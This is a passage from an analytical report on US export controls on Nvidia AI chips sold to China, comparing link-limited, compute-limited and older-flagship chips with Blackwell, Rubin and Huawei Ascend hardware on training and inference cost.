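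But the tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

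By then, the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it began to issue import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. However, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. James puts the US-approved allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, somewhat more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips in the records. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, most of the chips had to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

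Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its August forecast for that quarter had assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. The sales were still only 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue of $115.8 billion.

The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with other reports. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, it would cover 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. That could fit with a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. But AsiaOne also relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the same prices, they would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales to China, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

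On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H100's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia was under political pressure at the time. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

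### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting computing from a data centre in Malaysia and training its model over the internet. The US rules on physical exports did not restrict much of this until November 2026, when BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies getting round the export limits in this way.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule took effect on 19 November. A seller anywhere now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12,000,000 for those customers.

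Dividing that threshold by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips it allows:

- about 5,070 H20s
- about 760 H100s, H800s or H200s
- about 330 B200s, a Blackwell flagship with a TPP of about 36,000

These are small clusters for a leading laboratory. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would be 2.7 times over the limit. DePue estimated that each recent Chinese training run on Blackwell chips needed 500 to 3,000 of them, so even the smallest run would exceed the limit.

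Adding up TPP across a whole site closes off two older ways round the limits: splitting a large order into many weak chips and slowing the chips' links. Operators can't divide the chips between buildings either, because BIS also adds up data centres that are networked to work as one. The rule covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, which Morrison Foerster says they need to avoid "future export restrictions".

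Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is US-owned. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to be used for diversion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Congress may restrict chip exports to China further. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that agreement was growing on limiting them (CNA, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Lawmakers questioned people about Nvidia's H200 and H20 shipments in private sessions from 1 to 3 December (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December (Semblen, *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*).

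### Slow links, slow computing or an older chip

The three policies gave Chinese buyers very different chips. The table applies the calculations above to each one, with the same assumptions.

| | H800 (slower links) | H20 (slower computing) | H200 (older flagship, uncut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time compared with an H100 | 15% longer | 6 times as long | Same |
| Reading an 8,000-token prompt | 0.6 s | 4 s | 0.6 s |
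| Decoding on one chip, tokens per second | 300 | 800 | 1,840 |
| Decoding on eight chips, tokens per second | 12,800 | 12,800 | 21,500 |

The H200 matches or beats the other two chips on every measure in the table. Its only disadvantages are its age and the tariff. Of the three approaches, only cutting computing speed greatly slows training, and it slows decoding little or not at all.

The link-speed limit was a narrow measure that let Nvidia keep a large market, but DeepSeek and Moonshot avoided most of the performance loss from slower links, and few people now defend the limit.

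The case for selling the H20 to China depends on how much training models matters compared with running them. If the aim is to stop Chinese laboratories from developing leading models, a chip that takes six times as long to train one is a real obstacle, and Nvidia can keep earning money from it. Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Opponents reply that China can put good inference chips to military or commercial use, and that inference has become part of training. Their case is stronger now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become more important. The April 2025 notice reflected their view by naming the H20's two strengths, memory and links.

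Hardware limits have some use even though developers keep learning to do more with weak chips, which is why Gupta and colleagues object to such limits in general. A company that must buy six or seven times as many chips for the same training run also has to find the power, buildings and money for them.

Supporters of H200 sales argue that selling an older-generation chip leaves the United States ahead and keeps Chinese developers using American products. Kessler defended the January policy, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". The conditions on US supply, testing and screening are meant to limit the risk.

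Mast objects that BIS approved sales to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. Critics also doubt how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

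Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Beijing held back H200s that its companies wanted, apparently because it too expected large imports to weaken demand for Chinese chips. That supports the supporters' reasoning but undermines the policy, since the United States can't create dependence by approving sales that China refuses. Chinese companies had fewer chips than either government had licensed, and the shortage mattered more to them than link speed.

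## Does the gap widen with each generation?

An H200 gives less computing per dollar than Nvidia's newer chips, and it falls further behind with each new generation. On 4 October 2023, Grunewald and Aird wrote that they expected something similar for chips with slowed links. The A800 and H800 were already less cost-effective than the originals, they wrote, and the difference would likely be larger in the next generation because the export limit was fixed while flagships kept improving. They assumed that chipmakers would keep slowing only the links, as Nvidia had done twice.

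They were unsure how large the gap was and how much it would grow. They also thought the A800 and H800 performed nearly as well as the A100 and H100, so almost nobody would bother to smuggle the originals if enough of the cut-down versions were on sale.

Nobody could test the forecast directly, because BIS dropped the link-speed limit 13 days later and Nvidia then had no reason to slow the links on its next generation of chips, Blackwell. The only real example is the step from the A800 to the H800, where the gap did grow. The extra training time rose from 3 to 15 per cent in the calculations for a model as wide as GPT-3, and from about 5 to about 9 per cent in the estimates based on ByteDance's tests.

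### Holding faster chips to 400 GB/s

Nvidia has made NVLink faster in every generation. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, gives the A100's speed as 600 GB/s. Nvidia lists two-way speeds of 900 GB/s for Hopper, 1,800 for Blackwell and 3,600 for its successor, Rubin.

The table shows what would happen if a variant of each flagship had only 400 GB/s of chip-to-chip bandwidth. It uses the earlier calculation, which assumes a model as wide as GPT-3, eight chips sharing each layer, computing at half of peak speed, and no overlap between computing and communication. Rubin's computing speed comes from Nvidia's total for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips.

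| Flagship | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | NVLink, two-way | NVLink speed relative to the variant's | Extra training time on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 GB/s | 1.5 times | 3% |
| H100 | 989 | 900 GB/s | 2.25 times | 15% |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,800 GB/s | 4.5 times | 48% |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 3,600 GB/s | 9 times | 99% |

The forecast's reasoning therefore holds for this kind of training. On a B200, each layer takes 2.5 milliseconds of calculation and 0.4 milliseconds of data transfer. Slowing the links to 400 GB/s raises the transfer time to 1.8 milliseconds, the same as on an A800 or H800, because the amount of data doesn't change.

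Transfers have taken a similar share of the time on each flagship since the H100 (12 per cent on an H100, 14 per cent on a B200 and 12 per cent on a Rubin chip), because Nvidia sped up NVLink roughly in step with calculation. The gap grows because the variant's link speed stays the same. If the limit had risen so that each variant kept 44 per cent of its flagship's link speed, as the H800 did, the B200 variant would take 17 per cent longer than its flagship and the Rubin variant 15 per cent longer.

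Nvidia would probably have had to limit a B200 variant's NVLink to 400 GB/s again under the 2022 rule. The B200's NVLink has 18 connections of 100 GB/s each. If its PCIe also runs at 128 GB/s, like the H100's, five connections would bring the total to 628 GB/s, over the limit of 600, and four would bring it to 528. Nvidia describes Rubin's NVLink as over 14 times as fast as the latest PCIe, which implies about 250 GB/s for PCIe and leaves room for only three NVLink connections. A Rubin variant with 300 GB/s of NVLink would take 136 per cent longer than the flagship.

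Cutting a B200's computing speed instead of its link speed would have slowed training far more. To get under the 2022 limit that way, the chip would have had to drop to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training would have taken more than six times as long. Grunewald and Aird were probably right to expect more chips with slow links if the rule had stayed.

These losses would have been hard to make up with discounts. If chips are half the cost of a system, the price of a B200 variant would have to fall by 65 per cent to give as much computing per dollar as the flagship, and a Rubin variant with 400 GB/s links would have to be practically free.

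Such chips would still have been useful to buyers who could get nothing better. The B200 variant would finish a layer in 4.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 for an H800 and 6.4 for a full H100. But the gains would shrink with each generation. The Rubin variant would take 3.2 milliseconds, and no chip with 400 GB/s links could take less than 1.8, however fast it calculated.

### How far engineers could close the gap

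The H800's owners avoided most of its calculated loss, and some of their methods would also help on later chips. The next table shows the effect of several changes on both the variant and the flagship.

| Change | H800 | B200 with 400 GB/s | Rubin with 400 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| Four chips share each layer | 7% | 22% | 45% |
| Chips exchange half of their activations | 8% | 26% | 53% |
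| Perfect overlap | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit transfers | 27% | 84% | 305% |

Sharing each layer among four chips is realistic. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an article for SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia's benchmark of GPT-3 on 128 H100s does this even though eight are linked, because larger pieces of each matrix keep the chips busier. Through software alone, Nvidia raised the benchmark's MFU in 16-bit arithmetic from 34 per cent at the start of 2024 to 54 per cent by December, close to the half of peak speed assumed here. That 57 per cent gain in speed is larger than the loss calculated for a B200 variant, although better software usually speeds up the flagship too.

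Overlapping transfers with calculation would become harder with each generation. Transfers take 31 per cent as long as calculation on an H800 and would take 71 per cent as long on a B200 variant, so engineers would have to overlap nearly everything. On a Rubin variant, transfers would take 127 per cent as long, so the chips would spend some time waiting even with perfect software. The B200 variant would have the same problem when training in 8 bits.

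DeepSeek's way of training would also work less well on a cut-down B200. The H800's NVLink is just fast enough to hide the expert traffic of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model behind computation. The H800 does about 4,900 operations for each byte NVLink can carry, and the limit is 6,144. A cut-down B200 would do 11,250, compared with 2,500 for the normal B200.

The limit would matter less where NVLink isn't the bottleneck. When DeepSeek trained V3, NVLink took about 60 per cent as long as InfiniBand to deliver tokens to their experts. A B200 variant with the same network cards could use DeepSeek's layout without waiting for NVLink. With network cards twice as fast, NVLink would take about 25 per cent longer than InfiniBand and become the bottleneck. Companies that train mixture-of-experts models could therefore have avoided the widening gap for a while, but a fixed limit on NVLink would probably have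 slowed them eventually.

Wider models would also reduce the loss, but they would have to be much wider. To bring the B200 variant's loss down to the H800's 15 per cent, a model would need a width of about 43,000, more than two and a half times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

### From eight linked chips to 72

Blackwell also raised the number of chips NVLink can join, from eight in a Hopper server to 72 in a GB200 NVL72 rack. Nvidia offers the same 72-chip arrangement for Rubin. It lists total NVLink bandwidth as 7.2 terabytes per second for an eight-chip Hopper system, 130 for a Blackwell rack and 260 for a Rubin rack.

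The larger group matters most for serving mixture-of-experts models, whose experts no longer have to sit in different servers. Zhao and colleagues estimate DeepSeek-V3's top speed with one expert on each chip, first over InfiniBand and then on a GB200 NVL72, where each chip can send 900 GB/s. The change cuts the minimum time to produce a token from 14.76 milliseconds to 0.82, so a user could receive at most about 1,200 tokens per second instead of 67.

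The 18-fold difference between these ceilings measures what Blackwell's larger linked group could add. It doesn't measure the effect of the H800's slower NVLink, because H100 servers on the same InfiniBand have the lower ceiling too.

The 2022 rule limited the speed of each chip's links, but the entry that covered the A100 did not limit how many chips a maker could link. So Nvidia could in principle have built a 72-chip rack for China with 400 GB/s per chip. The table adds this hypothetical rack to DeepSeek's two cases.

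| Links between experts | One-way speed per chip | Shortest time per token | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-gigabit InfiniBand | 50 GB/s | 14.76 ms | 67 |
| 72-chip rack held to 400 GB/s two-way | 200 GB/s | 3.69 ms | 271 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 0.82 ms | about 1,200 |

The slowed rack's ceiling would be 4.5 times lower than the real rack's, but four times higher than an H100 cluster's. For this use, the number of chips connected by NVLink can matter as much as the speed of each link.

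Zhao and colleagues call the 1,200 figure purely theoretical, and it is especially optimistic for two reasons. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer, so a rack with 72 chips can't give each expert its own chip. The calculation also allows only 6.7 microseconds for each round of computing. Reading an expert's roughly 43 million parameters from memory, at one byte each, would take more than five microseconds at the B200's 8,000 GB/s, leaving very little time for the rest of the layer.

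### What Hopper and Blackwell cost in use

Inference measurements from 2026 show a large gap between the generations. SemiAnalysis runs the same models on different systems and compares the owner's cost per token. Its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares an H100, at $1.17 an hour, with a chip in a GB200 NVL72, at $1.86. SemiAnalysis also compares the H100 with the GB300 NVL72, a later Blackwell rack, at 40, 70 and 99 tokens per second per user.

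Two more comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the linked group's size, because each uses the same generation of chip in both systems. SemiAnalysis tests DeepSeek R1 on an ordinary eight-chip B300 server and on the 72-chip GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* does the same with a newer and larger model.

The table gives the cost per million tokens. In each row the service gets faster for the user from left to right, but the speeds and workloads differ between rows.

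| Model and systems | Slowest service | Middle | Fastest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: H100 / GB200 rack | $0.59 / $0.082 | $1.45 / $0.091 | $2.18 / $0.11 |
| R1: H100 / GB300 rack | $1.19 / $0.08 | $4.20 / $0.18 | $13.90 / $0.29 |
| R1: B300 server / GB300 rack | $0.080 / $0.052 | $0.366 / $0.135 | $0.651 / $0.667 |
| V4 Pro: B300 server / GB300 rack | $0.037 / $0.009 | $0.073 / $0.028 | $0.121 / $0.179 |

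The H100 costs 7 to 48 times as much per token as the Blackwell racks. Nvidia, citing SemiAnalysis data, advertises up to 35 times lower cost per token than Hopper for fast responses (Bacudo, 2026, *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*), which is within that range.

Specifications alone would suggest a much smaller gap. Per dollar of hourly cost, a GB300 chip has only about 20 per cent more memory bandwidth than an H100 and about 30 per cent more 8-bit computing speed. Memory size probably explains a good deal of the rest. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 GB. A server with eight H100s holds only 640 GB, so the model needs at least two servers and has to send some of its traffic through InfiniBand. An H800 has the same memory and network cards, so its owner would face the same problem. For serving a model of this size in 2026, the H800's age is a much bigger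 handicap than its slowed NVLink.

The rack itself contributes less, and how much depends on the service. It cuts the cost by a factor of 1.5 to 4 at slower and middle speeds but loses its advantage at the highest speeds. There the GB300 rack serves only 23 users at once with R1 and one user with V4 Pro, so the hardware's cost is spread over few tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* shows the same reversal on V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, where a million tokens cost $1.41 on the B300 server and $2.10 on the GB300 rack. In *Agentic Inference Costs*, which simulates AI agents working through long tasks, the GB300 rack costs 54 per cent more per token than an eight-chip B200 server at one setting.

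There is less evidence on training. Patel and Nishball estimated in August 2025 that a GB200 NVL72 cost a large cloud company $3.9 million with networking and storage, or about $54,000 per chip, compared with about $31,000 for an H100. Including running costs, the GB200 was about 1.6 times as expensive per chip, so it had to train at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. Its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times the H100's, so it could do nearly 60 per cent more training per dollar if both chips reach the same share of their peak.

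At that time no company had completed a large training run on the new racks. Patel and Nishball blamed immature software and the unreliable copper wiring that carries NVLink through the rack, which operators lacked good tools to diagnose. A larger linked group can therefore mean more downtime for a buyer, especially in its first year. Patel and Nishball expected large improvements by the end of 2025.

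### The H200 and the B30A against Blackwell

The chips that Washington considered for China after 2023 were not limited by link speed, so their cost gaps come from other differences. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes selling them, estimated two of these gaps in late 2025.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examines the B30A, a proposed chip with one of the B300's two computing dies and half its memory stacks. It would have had half the B300's computing speed and memory bandwidth at about half the price. The paper estimates that a B30A training cluster would cost about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same total performance. President Trump declined to approve the chip.

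*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to estimate that training on H200s costs about 50 per cent more than training on B300s. Both estimates assume eight-chip servers. A buyer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server in 8-bit arithmetic. The paper bases relative server prices on cloud rents of $22.58 an hour for eight H200s and $41.24 for eight B300s. Servers make up 71 per cent of the cost of a B300 cluster, the network between them 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent.

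Working through these assumptions gives the following costs, with the B300 cluster set at 100.

| | B300 | B30A | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 78 | 87 |
| Network | 19 | 38 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 124 | 145 |

More than half of the H200's extra cost, and about four-fifths of the B30A's, comes from the network. The method assumes that every chip needs equally expensive networking, however slow it is. If buyers gave weaker chips proportionally cheaper connections, the extra cost would fall to 22 per cent for the H200 and 5 per cent for the B30A. The B30A's energy figure is also doubtful, because it is based on the power ratio between H20 and H200 servers, and the H20 loses far more of its computing speed than the B30A would. But energy is too small a share of the total for this to change the result much.

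SemiAnalysis' hourly costs from July 2026 give a rough update. At $1.22 an hour for an H200 and $2.26 for a B300, the same amount of 8-bit computing costs 21 per cent more on the H200. The B200 has the same 8-bit speed as the B300 in Khan and colleagues' figures but costs $1.73 an hour, so the H200 is 59 per cent more expensive than the B200 for the same amount of computing. Khan and colleagues' estimate of 50 per cent lies between the two.

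The gap widens sharply with Rubin, at least in the number formats that Nvidia has improved most. SemiAnalysis puts a Rubin chip at $3.61 an hour. At that price, the H200 costs 37 per cent more than Rubin for the same work in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H200 costs about three times as much, based on the 17,500 trillion operations per second that Nvidia's data-centre figures imply for each Rubin chip. These comparisons use peak speeds, and the two chips will reach different shares of their peaks in real training.

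Number formats also create the greatest uncertainty about Blackwell, because its chips can calculate in 4 bits, unlike Hopper's. Khan and colleagues based their 50 per cent figure on 8-bit training because industry experts told them that no company was yet using Blackwell's full 4-bit speed to train large models. If companies learn to use it, the H200 would give only about a fifth as much training per dollar as the B300.

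For inference, Khan and colleagues estimate that the H200 costs from the same as Blackwell to five times as much. They start from Nvidia's earlier claim that a GB200 is 30 times as fast as an H200 and divide it by three factors:

- 2, because the claim compares 4-bit arithmetic on the GB200 with 8-bit on the H200
- 3.5, because it assumes that the H200s have poor links beyond eight chips
- 2.5, because the H200 is cheaper

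That leaves an advantage of 1.7 times. For slow responses, they replace 3.5 with 6, and the advantage disappears. The experts they consulted expected a gap of 2.5 to 5 times for large mixture-of-experts models at ordinary commercial speeds, with H200s linked only in groups of eight.

Their second factor depends on whether Chinese engineers can link more than eight Hopper chips over NVLink. In 2023 Nvidia advertised switches that could join up to 256, but it now offers groups of only eight. Khan and colleagues suggest that Chinese engineers might get larger groups working again, and note that Google once joined 16 A100s this way. If that failed, H200 owners would have to use InfiniBand for traffic that stays on NVLink in a Blackwell rack.

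SemiAnalysis measured much larger cost gaps for the H100, so five times may be too low for some services. But the H200 should do considerably better than the H100 on DeepSeek R1, because each chip has 141 GB of memory and one eight-chip server can hold the whole model. A direct test of H200s against Blackwell racks at the same response speed would show how much better.

The three kinds of restriction affect the gap differently over time. A fixed limit on links or computing widens it as flagships improve. A chip that is always half of the current flagship, as the B30A was of the B300, keeps the cost gap roughly the same in every generation. An old flagship such as the H200 falls behind until the government approves a newer one. BIS can also narrow the gap by raising its limits, as it did in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

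### Chinese-made chips

Chinese buyers can also turn to domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C's listed specifications are not far below Hopper's. Blablová and Rahman list it at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 76 per cent of the H100's speed. Its interconnect bandwidth is 540 GB/s, more than the H800's. In the training example above, the 910C would take only 18 per cent longer than the H800 if both chips reached half of their peak speed.

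In practice the gap is wider. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60 per cent of the H100's performance. Developers also complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented, so many Chinese teams have used Ascend chips for inference and kept their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman concluded in July 2025 that China would probably remain at least one generation behind in hardware for the next few years. They wrote that Chinese companies could still train leading models, but at much greater expense.

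Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, which together have about 1.8 times the 16-bit speed of 72 B200s. Each chip's links run at less than half the speed of Blackwell's NVLink, but the group is large enough to give each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts its own chip. At 270 GB/s in each direction, DeepSeek's formula gives a ceiling of about 370 tokens per second per user, more than five times the ceiling for an H100 or H800 cluster on InfiniBand.

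Huawei's CloudMatrix needs a lot of hardware and electricity. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much computing per watt. Each CloudMatrix system also needs 384 working chips, and Huawei currently can't make enough of them.

McGuire's main argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, is about supply. McGuire compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and finds that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei planned no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027, and its new chips for 2026 were to have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C.

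A few months earlier, Blablová and Rahman estimated that the gap was only threefold. Their figure was lower than McGuire's mostly because they compared 16-bit speeds, while McGuire used TPP, which counts Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. By the 16-bit measure, a Rubin chip is 5.3 times as fast as a 910C. The gap is growing by either measure, but the larger figure will matter to developers only if they can use the shorter formats.

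McGuire estimates a wider gap in total output. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 2 million in 2026, they would supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's chips in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. By 2027 the figure would fall to 2 per cent. The Institute for Progress similarly expected Huawei's production in 2026 to equal 1 to 2 per cent of the output of all US chip designers.

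News from 2026 is consistent with an industry that is growing but still small. Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, from the opinion newsletter Dossier. That is about a tenth of Nvidia's total revenue in a single quarter that autumn. This 60 per cent increase is well below the 150 per cent growth in chip numbers that McGuire assumed, though revenue depends on prices as well as output.

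Chinese developers have shown that they can train large models on these chips, as China Telecom did with 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. We can't infer much about the cost per unit of computing from its success, because a company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips may accept a high cost.
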